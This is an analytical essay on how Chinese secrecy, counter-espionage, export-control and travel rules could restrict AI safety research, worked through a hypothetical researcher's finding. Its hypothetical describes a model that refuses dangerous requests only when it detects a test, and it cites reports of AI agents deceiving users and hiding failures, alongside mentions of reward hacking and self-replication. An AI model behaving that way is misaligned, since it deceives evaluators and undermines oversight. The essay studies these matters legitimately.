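# How China's secrecy, counter-espionage and travel rules constrain its AI safety researchers

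## Chinese AI safety researchers and the rules that apply to them

AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI systems. In China, universities, state-backed laboratories, companies and a few policy institutes do this work, and they publish much of it as papers, test results and reports. Researchers there work under security laws that the state has tightened since 2023. The legislature revised the Counter-espionage Law that year and the State Secrets Law in 2024. In 2026, government agencies began requiring some leading AI staff at private firms to get permission before travelling abroad.

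Chinese law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that the state has classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know about during a limited period. Nothing on the public record shows that China has classified all of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day, as a state secret. If it did, the classification would affect safety researchers as well as the engineers who build the models, because both groups work with the same model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training records and test logs.

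### Who does the work

Universities, a private company and two research institutes all contributed to a burst of work in 2026 on OpenClaw, a widely used autonomous AI agent, and they are a fair sample of the field. Issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, lists a security framework from Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group, and an audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute. It also lists a vulnerability disclosure, with a patch, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

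The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory works on a larger scale. According to the newsletter Import AI, the lab's researchers assessed the safety of some 20 Chinese and Western language models in a report of about 100 pages, and their findings were close to those of Western laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June 2026 on reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing it as its designers intended.

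The policy side is small and close to government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the national expert committee on AI governance (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

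Very few people in China work on AI safety full time outside a state body, a university or a company. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, a graduate in China who worries about AI risk finds an underfunded doctoral track or a handful of jobs, and independent organisations have "basically no money". Part of the cause is the Charity Law of 2016, which puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Private donors also have not built the kind of funding network that supports safety groups in the West. A researcher whose employer's work became classified would therefore have almost nowhere else in the country to continue the same work.

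### How open the work is now

Counts of the field's output are patchy. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, and named 11 key groups that had written a substantial portion of them. That rate is more than two years old, and ChinaTalk describes technical safety research as still growing. For AI research as a whole, The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 5,000 papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. Mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the output of the top 50 institutions, and Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities took the first four places. Safety papers are only a small part of that total, but the figure shows how much Chinese AI research still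 goes through international peer review.

Some of what Chinese AI safety researchers publish concerns capabilities that a nervous government might want to keep quiet. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions Chinese papers that measure the risk of AI agents copying themselves. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and reported that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In a separate report, the same think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the near-term likelihood was low. Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform, and in August 2026 it announced in *AI Safety in China* that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

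Senior figures also speak in the official press. In January 2026 Zeng Yi, who heads a safety and governance institute in Beijing, told the *People's Daily* that present safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, takes his remarks, and similar ones by Xue Lan, as a sign that both men keep closely to the Party's international strategy. That seems correct but incomplete. Zeng paired his warning with an endorsement of Xi Jinping's governance initiative, so the interview is better evidence that the subject may be discussed than that dissent on it is allowed.

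Companies disclose much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, including nine whose results were available by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firms may have run tests privately. Secrecy laws are not needed to explain why they publish so little, because China's binding rules do not require developers to assess frontier models for dangerous capabilities or to publish their findings.

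One episode shows that officials can redirect safety-relevant information without classifying it. The developer Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed to list only those already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the ledger has since disappeared from Z.ai's website, and that the company now promises there to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. China has special rules on vulnerability disclosure, so the case is only partly comparable to publishing a paper about a model's behaviour.

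### Whether the state already classifies frontier AI

Public evidence from 2026 suggests that China treats advanced AI as a strategic asset and guards it with tools other than classification. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions. According to RANE's summary of the talks, *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials said they could make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. The idea was only under discussion, and it concerned companies' property. The government would have had less need for a new offence if it had already classified the technology.

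On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that "safety performance" is one of the measures that count towards the top ten, so a model could need a licence because it is unusually safe. Another item would prohibit export altogether. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes it as covering AI that is highly successful at, among other things, writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes (sealed environments for testing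 software) and replicating itself. Safety researchers build and test systems with these abilities in order to measure them.

The draft still leaves wide room for open work. It exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, and offers automatic licensing for exports that involve open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register covered exports, and the registration form includes a question about the technology's secrecy grade. This suggests the ministries think some AI technology might have one, but the question may equally be routine wording, and it is weak evidence that any particular model does.

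Outside observers disagree about the motive behind the talk of export controls. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford DigiChina forum, thought it unclear whether the talk came from real worry about AI systems escaping human control or from fear of losing know-how. The answer would matter to safety researchers, because a government worried about losing control of AI has a reason to keep their findings circulating.

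Leading Chinese groups still publish on frontier risks, and no public source documents a general classification of frontier AI as secret. This evidence cannot rule out secret projects, because a body that classifies a project has no duty to announce it. Some military AI work is presumably secret in China, as it is elsewhere.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

How firmly a restriction binds, and whether a researcher can read it at all, depends on its rank in China's legal hierarchy. Laws, such as the State Secrets Law, rank just below the constitution, and the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next and usually fill in a law's details. For example, the regulation that implements the State Secrets Law sets out how employers must manage people before, during and after they hold a post that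 involves secrets (China Justice Observer, *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law*, 2024).

Ministry rules rank below laws and State Council regulations. A ministry may not use them to reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation or decision. When someone sues a government body, the court must apply laws and regulations but only "refers" to ministry rules, so it has some room to disregard a rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking law or regulation.

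Unpublished instructions rank below all of these, but they can matter more than a statute to a researcher planning a conference trip. They may come as an internal notice, a telephone call or a comment from an official to a company's management. The travel controls on AI staff at private firms appear to be of this kind. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites unnamed people who said that agencies had informed founders, researchers and executives individually, and had chosen them more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer. People informed this way may have no text to consult, and so no way to tell the limits of the restriction.

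### The bodies that apply them

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection runs the secrecy system. It inspects other bodies and, with the ministry in charge of each sector, draws up the official lists of what counts as secret. But the organisations that produce secrets identify them and, under the 2024 law, must review them every year, according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law*. An official at the researcher's own institution may therefore be the first to decide whether a piece of research is secret.

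The Ministry of State Security handles espionage. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes it as overseeing China's intelligence and secret police apparatus. The minister, Chen Yixin, listed six major AI risks in a September 2026 article, beginning with threats to political and ideological security. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in cyber capability. The ministry that would investigate a suspected leak therefore already regards AI itself as a security matter.

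The Ministry of Science and Technology shares responsibility for secrets that arise in research, and it co-sponsored the October export draft. The National Immigration Administration checks travellers at the border and turns back those whom another authority has barred from leaving. Journalists covering the new approval system for AI staff refer only to "government agencies", so it is unclear which office decides on a given trip.

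The main instruments, with the date on which each took effect or came to light, are these:

- July 2015: National Security Law, the framework statute for the whole field.
- November 2015: provisions on secrecy in science and technology, a ministry rule.
- 2020: addition of algorithms to the export-control catalogue.
- 1 July 2023: revised Counter-espionage Law.
- 1 May 2024: revised State Secrets Law.
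- 1 September 2024: State Council regulation implementing the State Secrets Law.
- 2025: measures on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities.
- May 2026: press reports of exit approval, meaning permission before each trip abroad, for AI staff at private firms.
- September 2026: press reports that exit approval now extends to some of their families.
- 15 September 2026: rules on exit bans, which forbid a person to leave the country.

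The last two entries surfaced in the same month, but The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) treats them as separate measures. People were told of the family requirement privately, and it allows travel with Beijing's approval. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the exit-ban rules apply to citizens generally, including those whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

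### One finding, three models

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the status of the model. A researcher in Beijing gives a language model a set of dangerous requests, and it refuses them when they are worded like a standard safety test but complies when they are worded like ordinary use. She changes one cue at a time to rule out other explanations and finds that the model behaves safely only when it detects a test. Its good safety scores are therefore weak evidence that it is safe in ordinary use, and other models trained in the same way may share the fault.

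This scenario is plausible. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities among the risks of advanced models, and The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents had deceived users and hidden failures in tests. The researcher wants to publish the result, warn someone who can act on it, and ask a colleague abroad to check it.

In version A, the developer has openly released the model. Anyone with enough computing power, in China or abroad, can download the weights and repeat the experiment. The model is therefore not secret, but her unpublished notes and any other data she used might still be.

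In version B, the model belongs to a private company that has not released it, and the researcher has access as an employee or under contract. The state has classified nothing, but the company has trade secrets and a confidentiality agreement with her. The model may be large enough to fall under the proposed export controls, and she may be on a travel list that she has never seen.

In version C, the model belongs to a classified project within a state-led AI programme, where the government directs frontier development. No public evidence shows that such a programme exists. Here the weights and test logs are state secrets, and perhaps the project's existence is too. Her experiment is identical to the one in version A, but nobody outside the project can repeat it or learn that there is a fault to look for.

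## How scientific work becomes a state secret

In China, a scientific result becomes a state secret when a body with the power to classify decides that a leak could harm the country, and records who may know the result and how long the restriction lasts. The State Secrets Law defines what can be secret and at what level. A 2024 State Council regulation and 2025 classification rules set out the procedure, and 2015 provisions add criteria for science and technology. None of these texts mentions artificial intelligence, so whether a particular model or finding is secret depends on general wording and on official lists that outsiders may have no right to read.

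### The definition and the three levels

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret in Article 2 as a matter that bears on national security and interests, is classified through legal procedure, and is restricted to a limited group of people for a limited time. An English translation refers to matters with a "vital bearing" on national security, but the Chinese text has no word for "vital", so the threshold is lower than the translation suggests.

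Article 13 lists the fields in which secrets can arise, including defence, foreign affairs, the economy, criminal investigation, and science and technology. A matter in one of these fields qualifies if leaking it "may harm" the country's security and interests, so officials need not show that harm is likely. The article also covers any other matter that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection decides to add.

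The law classes a secret as "top secret" if a leak would do extremely serious damage, "secret" if the damage would be serious, and "confidential" if a leak would do any lesser damage. English names for the levels vary. The science ministry's standard for technical reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, calls them "most confidential", "classified" and "confidential". It also has a "restricted" grade below all three for reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information, so a report can contain no state secrets and still have a limited readership.

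The procedural condition gives researchers some protection, because a result that nobody has classified does not yet meet the definition. This protection is limited, because investigators handling a suspected leak ask the secrecy administration whether the material was a state secret, and the administration bases its answer on the law and the official lists. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the regulation that implements the law, does not limit this assessment to documents that already carried a secrecy mark. A researcher with an unmarked file could plausibly learn only during an investigation that the authorities regard it as secret.

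### What changed in 2024

The legislature left the core of the law alone in 2024 and changed mainly how officials run the system. NPC Observer's *保守国家秘密法（修订）* sets the 2010 law, the draft of October 2023 and the final text side by side, and the changes that matter most to research are these:

| Subject | 2010 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a state secret | Article 2 | Same wording |
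| Science and technology as a field for secrets | Article 9 | Same wording, now in Article 13 |
| Party leadership | No provision | Article 3 puts secrecy work under the Communist Party |
| Official lists of secrets | Officials issue them and adjust them as circumstances change | Article 15 adds that their scope must be necessary, reasonable and properly assessed |
| Classifying material based on existing secrets | One sentence of Article 13, with no name for the practice | Separate Article 18 on derivative classification |
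| Review of existing secrets | "Regularly" | Every year |
| Combined data | No provision | Article 36 |
| Longest ordinary terms | 30, 20 and 10 years | Same |

The Party already directed secrecy work before 2024. In a county government's notice on the new law, *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), an unnamed official calls the Party's leadership of this work a tradition and a political principle that the revision has now written into law. Under Article 3, a central leadership body sets national strategy and major policy on secrecy. If that body decided to treat frontier AI as secret, officials could carry out the decision by changing the lists, without the legislature having to amend the law.

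Some of the changes favour openness. At the yearly review, an institution must lift the classification early if publication would do no harm or if the official list no longer covers the matter. To extend a term, it must decide again on the level, the term and who may read the material. Officials face disciplinary action if they neglect the review and this has serious consequences. Other changes widen control, especially the new provisions on data and on "work secrets", which are official information below the level of a state secret.

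The 2024 revision did little to change how the law treats scientific work. The new Article 10 encourages scientific research, but only into technology for protecting secrets, and it gives officials no new grounds for classifying a laboratory's work. The 2023 draft also mentioned mastering "core key technologies" in this field, but the legislature removed the phrase. Officials could already classify scientific work under the 2010 law, so the threat to AI researchers predates 2024.

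### The official lists and the power to classify

The secrecy administration's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), ministry-level rules that took effect on 1 May 2025, set out the detailed procedure. They replaced the interim rules, *国家秘密定密管理暂行规定* (2014), and a separate 2017 measure on the official lists. Their stated principle is that classification should be minimal and precise. This wording is unchanged from the interim rules, so it does not signal a new policy.

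Officials start with the classification catalogue for their sector, which sets out what is secret. The secrecy administration issues these catalogues, alone or with the central body in charge of the sector, except for military ones, which the Central Military Commission issues. Each catalogue has a main text describing the basic scope of secrets in the field and an itemised list. The list gives each item's name, secrecy level and maximum secrecy period, who may know it, and the rank of the institution where it can arise. Drafters must consult experts in the field. Each institution with classification powers then uses the relevant catalogues to draw up a table of its own secrets, listing the department or post that produces each one.

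Article 8 requires officials to announce a catalogue only "within the relevant scope", and lets them classify its contents. A researcher outside that scope can read the law, the regulation and the rules in full and still not know whether the catalogue covers a certain kind of test result.

An authority's rank determines which levels of secrecy it can assign. Central and provincial bodies can classify at all three levels, and the authorities of larger cities can classify at the lower two. They can delegate this power in writing, usually for no more than five years, to an institution that has produced an average of at least six new secrets a year over the past three years or that carries out a classified task for them. That institution cannot delegate the power further.

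Since 2024, the national and provincial secrecy administrations have been able to grant the power to classify information directly to institutions that have no superior body to ask, or whose secrets span several sectors. This route suits private AI companies, which, unlike state institutes, often have no ministry above them. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, misleadingly describes the change as central authorities delegating downwards in limited circumstances, such as urgency. Ordinary delegation was already in the 2010 law, and neither the 2024 law nor the 2025 rules make urgency a condition.

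An institution that produces something on the list but lacks the power to classify it must first protect the material, then immediately ask a superior body with that power to decide on its classification. If it has no superior, it asks either the secrecy administration or the ministry responsible for the subject.

### From a proposal to a marked document

The head of an institution is its responsible officer for classification, and can designate deputies or department heads to share the work. The person handling the matter proposes a classification level, how long it should last and who may read the material. The responsible officer approves or changes the proposal, and the institution keeps a written record of both people and the catalogue item they relied on. Both must be trained in the procedure and know the relevant catalogues. In a laboratory, the proposal could well come from the researcher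 who obtained the result.

Under the State Council's regulation, the institution is supposed to classify a secret as soon as it arises, so the decision should come before a paper is written, let alone peer reviewed.

The officer must apply the secrecy level given in the catalogue but has some discretion over how long the secrecy lasts. The officer picks a reasonable period in days, months or years, up to the catalogue's maximum, or sets a date or condition for the secrecy to end. A condition must be clear, specific and reasonable. A secret can be indefinite only if the catalogue specifies an indefinite term.

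The law sets maximum secrecy terms of 30 years for top secret matters, 20 for those at the middle level and 10 for those at the lowest, unless another provision applies. Under the 2025 rules, these maximums are also the defaults, which apply when the document shows no term, date or condition and nobody has given written notice of one. If an officer forgets to write "two years" on a set of test results at the lowest level, the results stay secret for ten years unless someone declassifies them in a yearly review. After ten years, a finding about an AI model would be mainly of historical interest.

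Access to the secret should be limited to as few people as the work allows, named individually where possible. A researcher needs approval from the head of her institution, or someone the head has designated, to share it with another colleague there. She needs the consent of the body that classified the matter to share it with anyone outside the institutions already cleared. Whoever shares the material bears the risk of a mistake. Under the secrecy administration's rules on leak investigations (*泄密案件查处办法*), in force since 2018, a secret that has passed beyond the people authorised to know it counts as leaked unless it can be shown that no unauthorised person learned it.

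Finally, the institution marks the document with its secrecy level and term, separated by a star. A classified research project can be only partly secret. If staff can clearly separate the secret parts from the rest, Article 31 requires the institution to mark those parts, which the rules call secret points. If they cannot, the institution may explain the secret parts in a note or an annex instead.

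Under the rules, an officer who classifies too much or too little faces correction and, if the consequences are serious, discipline. But the two errors probably carry different risks in practice. If a leak follows a failure to classify, the State Council's regulation provides for separate discipline and, where the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution. Classifying a harmless result cannot lead to such a leak. A cautious officer who is unsure about a finding therefore has a reason to choose secrecy, even though the rules call for keeping it to a minimum.

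### Secrets made from other secrets

The procedure described so far is original classification, which applies when an institution produces something new that a catalogue covers. Derivative classification applies to new material based on an existing secret. It doesn't require the power to classify, so a small university group without the power to classify its own discoveries can, and must, classify what it writes from a secret file. The new material normally has the same secrecy level, term and circle of people allowed access as its source.

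The State Council's regulation requires derivative classification when new material is identical to an existing secret, touches one of its secret points, or summarises, compiles or spells out its contents. It also requires derivative classification when the body that classified the original has given explicit instructions for material that uses the secret. A table compiled from secret training logs would clearly fall under the rule, as would a paragraph summarising them.

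Under Article 29 of the 2025 rules, institutions should not classify material merely because it arose from work on a secret, if it does not summarise, compile or spell out the secret's contents. A canteen rota for a secret project, for example, should not be classified. This limit could also matter for research, since a general observation about how models behave is not obviously a summary of any one model's secrets. But the State Council's regulation ranks above the rules, and it still requires classification where the material involves a secret point or the original classifier has given instructions.

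When the original is declassified, an institution that holds a document derived from it must declassify that document too. If the institution is unsure whether the original has been declassified, it can ask the original classifier.

### Combined data and gaps in the catalogue

Data can become secret by accumulation. A million logs of a model's answers may reveal how it was trained or where it fails, even if each one is harmless on its own. Under Article 35 of the 2025 rules, an institution must tighten its security if the combined data match an item in a catalogue. If the catalogue has no such item, but the data have reached "a certain precision or scale" and meet the law's general tests of harm, the institution must first protect them and then report to the central body in charge of the field for a decision.

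The rules set no numerical threshold for precision or scale. This makes it hard for people who run large evaluations, which combine many individually unremarkable results, to tell when a dataset has become a state secret. Until the central body issues guidance, two institutions could reasonably classify the same data differently.

Other kinds of information can also become secret without being in the catalogue. When a matter seems to meet the law's definition of a state secret but no catalogue covers it, the State Council's regulation requires the institution to propose a secrecy level, a term and the circle of people allowed to know, protect the material accordingly and report within ten working days. Most institutions report to the provincial secrecy administration, but central state bodies and anyone proposing the top level report to the national one. The administration then has ten working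 days to decide. A new kind of AI risk that nobody had thought of when the catalogue was written could therefore become secret within about a month.

### What officials may not classify

Article 29 of the 2025 rules also bars officials from classifying four kinds of matter:

- anything that the public needs to know widely or take part in;
- work secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy;
- anything that is already lawfully public, or whose circle of readers nobody can control;
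- anything that laws, regulations or other state provisions require to be disclosed.

The rules contain no test of the public's need to know and give the public no part in the decision. The exclusion is therefore less useful to outsiders than it first appears, for instance to a safety researcher who believes the public needs to know about a dangerous fault in a widely used model. The exclusion for "lawfully" public information does not cover a document merely because it has leaked, but the other half of that exclusion could apply if the document becomes impossible to control.

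The exclusion of trade secrets looks very useful to private companies, since unreleased weights and training methods are usually trade secrets. It prevents officials from classifying information simply because a company wants to keep it from competitors. Its effect is less clear when a leak would also harm the nation, because the special provisions on science make lost competitiveness a ground for classification, and neither set of rules specifies how to treat a trade secret that also meets that ground.

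### The tests for science and technology

In *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration set rules for national science and technology secrets, meaning state secrets found in scientific plans, programmes, projects or results. Article 9 requires classification if a leak could weaken the country's defence or public security, lower its international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back its long-term economic and social development, or damage its reputation, rights or foreign relations.

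These grounds are broad. Almost any advance that put a Chinese laboratory ahead of its foreign rivals could lower the country's competitiveness if it leaked, yet Chinese laboratories routinely publish such advances, so officials evidently do not apply the test literally. Article 9 narrows the test by referring to a separate science and technology catalogue, which the secrecy administration and the science ministry draw up together. The 2015 provisions do not reproduce that catalogue, so a reader cannot tell from them which AI methods or results it covers, if any.

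Article 10 adds that scientific work should not in principle be classified as top secret unless a leak would do particularly serious harm. The law already reserves the top level for harm of that degree, so this provision is better read as a reminder to use that level sparingly than as an additional safeguard.

The exclusions in Article 11 have more force. Officials may not classify scientific matters that are already public in China or abroad, or whose circulation they cannot effectively control. Nor may they classify work that is not internationally competitive and has no bearing on defence or public security, or traditional crafts that are already in circulation or depend on natural conditions. Unlike the 2025 rules, Article 11 does not require the earlier publication to have been lawful. As worded, it bars officials from classifying a result that a foreign team has already published, even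 if a Chinese team found it independently.

Article 15 extends the duty to protect first and ask afterwards further than the general rules do. It binds individuals as well as institutions, and it begins as soon as they produce something that needs classification. An institution without the power to classify applies to its superior, then to the responsible ministry and, if it has neither, to the provincial science department. An individual applies to the provincial department only after an evaluation has found the result mature and reliable. If the technology needs official approval before it enters the market, the application goes to the ministry that grants the approval. Article 15 sets no deadline for an answer, so a researcher who asks may have to keep a finding secret for an unknown period.

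Classification can also come before there is any result. Article 17 tells institutions to consider it when they draw up research plans and programmes, approve a project, evaluate its results and formally accept the finished work. Researchers can therefore join a project that is already secret. At each classification the institution must also settle the core points, the parts that it has to keep safe. Article 19 lists what these mainly include:

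- national strategies, policies and special programmes unsuitable for publication;
- the goals, technical route and development process of a secret project;
- resources, items, data and information in sensitive fields;
- key know-how, parameters and processes;
- secret uses of a scientific result;
- other core information whose leak would harm national security and interests.

Several of these fit AI closely. "Parameters" here probably means the settings of an industrial or technical process, since the authors were writing in 2015 about science in general. But if the term covers settings such as a furnace's temperature, it would be odd to exclude a model's weights.

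The provisions also require early declassification in some cases, including when a secret has already spread beyond remedy, when the catalogue no longer covers it, or when publication would do no harm. The original classifier or its superior makes the decision, so a researcher who sees a secret method described on a foreign website cannot decide for herself that it is no longer secret. Institutions must also file their classification decisions with the science authorities, who can tell them to correct mistakes.

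The 2015 provisions appear to be still in force in their original form. The heading of the official text lists only their issue on 16 November 2015, and the science ministry uses that line to record amendments, as it did for the February 2026 revision of its rules on research misconduct, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026). This evidence is indirect, and a new version could still be in preparation. If the 2015 text is still in force, the main test for scientific secrets predates both the current State Secrets Law and the era of large language models. Defence science follows separate rules.

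### The three versions of the case

The researcher in Beijing found that a model refuses dangerous requests only when it detects a test. In version A, the developer has openly released the model. Both the 2015 provisions and the 2025 rules clearly forbid classifying its weights, because they are public and nobody can control who has them.

Her finding is different because it is not public yet. An official who wanted to suppress it could argue that publication would damage the country's reputation, which is one of the four harms. The argument against classification is better, because anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the experiment, so no Chinese body can control who learns the result. Classification would be hard to justify unless she had used secret data or test methods from another project.

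In version B, the model belongs to a private company that has not released the weights and can control access to them. The published texts do not settle whether this work is a state secret. If the model is among the best in the world, the exclusion for work that is not internationally competitive does not apply either. The company can argue that trade secrets are excluded, while an official can argue that disclosure would harm national competitiveness. A catalogue entry on large models would probably settle the dispute, but neither the researcher nor an outside lawyer can be sure of being allowed to see one.

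The finding is even harder to categorize. A rival could learn little from it about how to build a competing model, but someone could use it to get around the model's safeguards. If the company believed that the finding might need classification, it would have to protect it and ask whether it is secret. Under the procedure for matters outside the catalogue, the company would be due an answer within weeks, but Article 15 of the science provisions sets no time limit. The company could not circulate the finding while it waited, even if the finding turned out never to have been secret.

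In version C, the state has already classified the weights and test logs. A table of the model's answers taken from those logs would be derivative material, with the same classification level, secrecy term and circle of people allowed access. The same applies to a description of the training process that explains the fault, since the technical route of a secret project is one of the core points in Article 19.

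It is less certain whether she could state the fault in general terms. The sentence "Some models behave safely only when they detect a test" does not summarise any particular log, and researchers elsewhere have published similar observations about other models. She could argue that the sentence is not secret if the project's managers had marked only the weights and the training method as secret points. That argument would fail if they had also marked the evaluation results, or had ordered that anything learned from the model be classified at the same level as the model.

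## Whether AI safety research would be classified

Officials have the legal power to classify at least some AI safety research, but the rules do not settle whether they would use it. The argument that they would has three premises:

1. If the state directed the development of frontier AI, it would classify the programme.
2. The classification would cover safety research as well as the work that makes models more capable.
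3. Safety researchers outside the programme would have to join it or lose access to the most capable models.

If all three are true, Chinese research on the dangers of the most advanced models would largely disappear from public view. Nobody has shown that such a programme exists, so the evidence has to come from past secret projects, current AI policy and the content of safety research itself.

### Earlier secret programmes

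China developed its first nuclear weapons and its first satellite in secret. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. The government announced these successes quickly but hid many of the people and methods behind them for much longer. Wang Ganchang, an internationally known physicist, worked on the bomb under the name Wang Jing and dropped out of public life for 17 years. Yu Min, who did much of the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb, was unknown to the public until the late 1980s.

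A recent project used similar methods. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines etch the circuits of the most advanced chips, and ASML is the only company that sells them. The team finished the prototype in early 2025. When the report came out that December, the machine was producing extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip.

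One recruit received an identity card in a false name, according to a person familiar with his hiring, and found former ASML colleagues working under aliases. A second person independently confirmed the false cards. Both said the project was classified and that nobody outside the compound could know what the recruits were building or even that they were there. Huawei coordinates much of the wider effort, and its semiconductor staff often sleep on site during the working week. Its teams work isolated from each other, and those with more sensitive tasks have restricted access to phones.

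All of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to Reuters. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) takes the detail about false names from Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation.

The lithography project is a closer precedent for AI than the bomb programme. Huawei's role shows that the state can run a secret programme through a commercial company, and most of China's frontier AI expertise is in such companies. China also made its semiconductor goals public while concealing the Shenzhen laboratory. It could similarly let companies release open models while keeping a separate AI project secret.

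However, the nuclear, satellite and lithography programmes are a biased sample, because they were chosen for their secrecy. China also built its high-speed railways and the C919 airliner under state direction, and publicised both. The Science and Technology Progress Law, as revised in 2021, provides for both secrecy and openness. Article 106 establishes a secrecy system for science, and Article 95 promotes open science. Article 28 calls for a "whole-nation system" that concentrates the country's resources on core technologies, but neither it nor Article 106 makes secrecy a condition of state direction.

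The secret projects also had reasons for secrecy that an AI programme might lack. The nuclear programme was making weapons. The lithography team depended on former ASML staff and on second-hand parts, sometimes bought through intermediaries that masked the final buyer, and publicity could have cut off both. An AI programme would have similar reasons for secrecy if it served the military or relied on smuggled chips, but fewer if it aimed at commercial leadership.

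### Open models and commercial interests

In late 2026, Chinese companies still release many of their best models with open weights. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the statement as settled policy. Xi next called for security and controllability, and his wording on openness dates from a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

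He also explains that China's open models have put Chinese technology into use around the world and helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and that they may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also suit companies short of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware. A company whose model became a state secret would lose nearly all of these benefits, so the leading developers have strong commercial reasons to resist classification.

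Some officials and legal experts want tighter limits. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes talks in which the commerce ministry, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models. It also describes a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. A model restricted to domestic use would not be a state secret if ordinary Chinese customers could still use it.

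The draft export rules of October also stop well short of classification. Under a licensing system, some foreigners may receive the technology. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that automatic licences for open-source work would let exports go ahead as soon as the exporter registers them. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster has an interest in presenting the system as painless, but it was clearly telling other developers that they could keep releasing models.

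The proposed controls would cover more models as models grow. As of 20 October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the two-trillion-parameter threshold. It counted none above the training-compute threshold, which is about five times what the largest Chinese training runs have used. Alibaba has been planning models of five to ten trillion parameters since September, according to The Straits Times. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

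By November, Alibaba had already released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. These look like the two warning signs that Webster's newsletter, Transpacifica, listed in July in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*: closed releases from developers that used to publish their best models, and open models with limits that the government requires. But Alibaba had first kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and there is no public evidence that officials ordered the cuts to cyber abilities.

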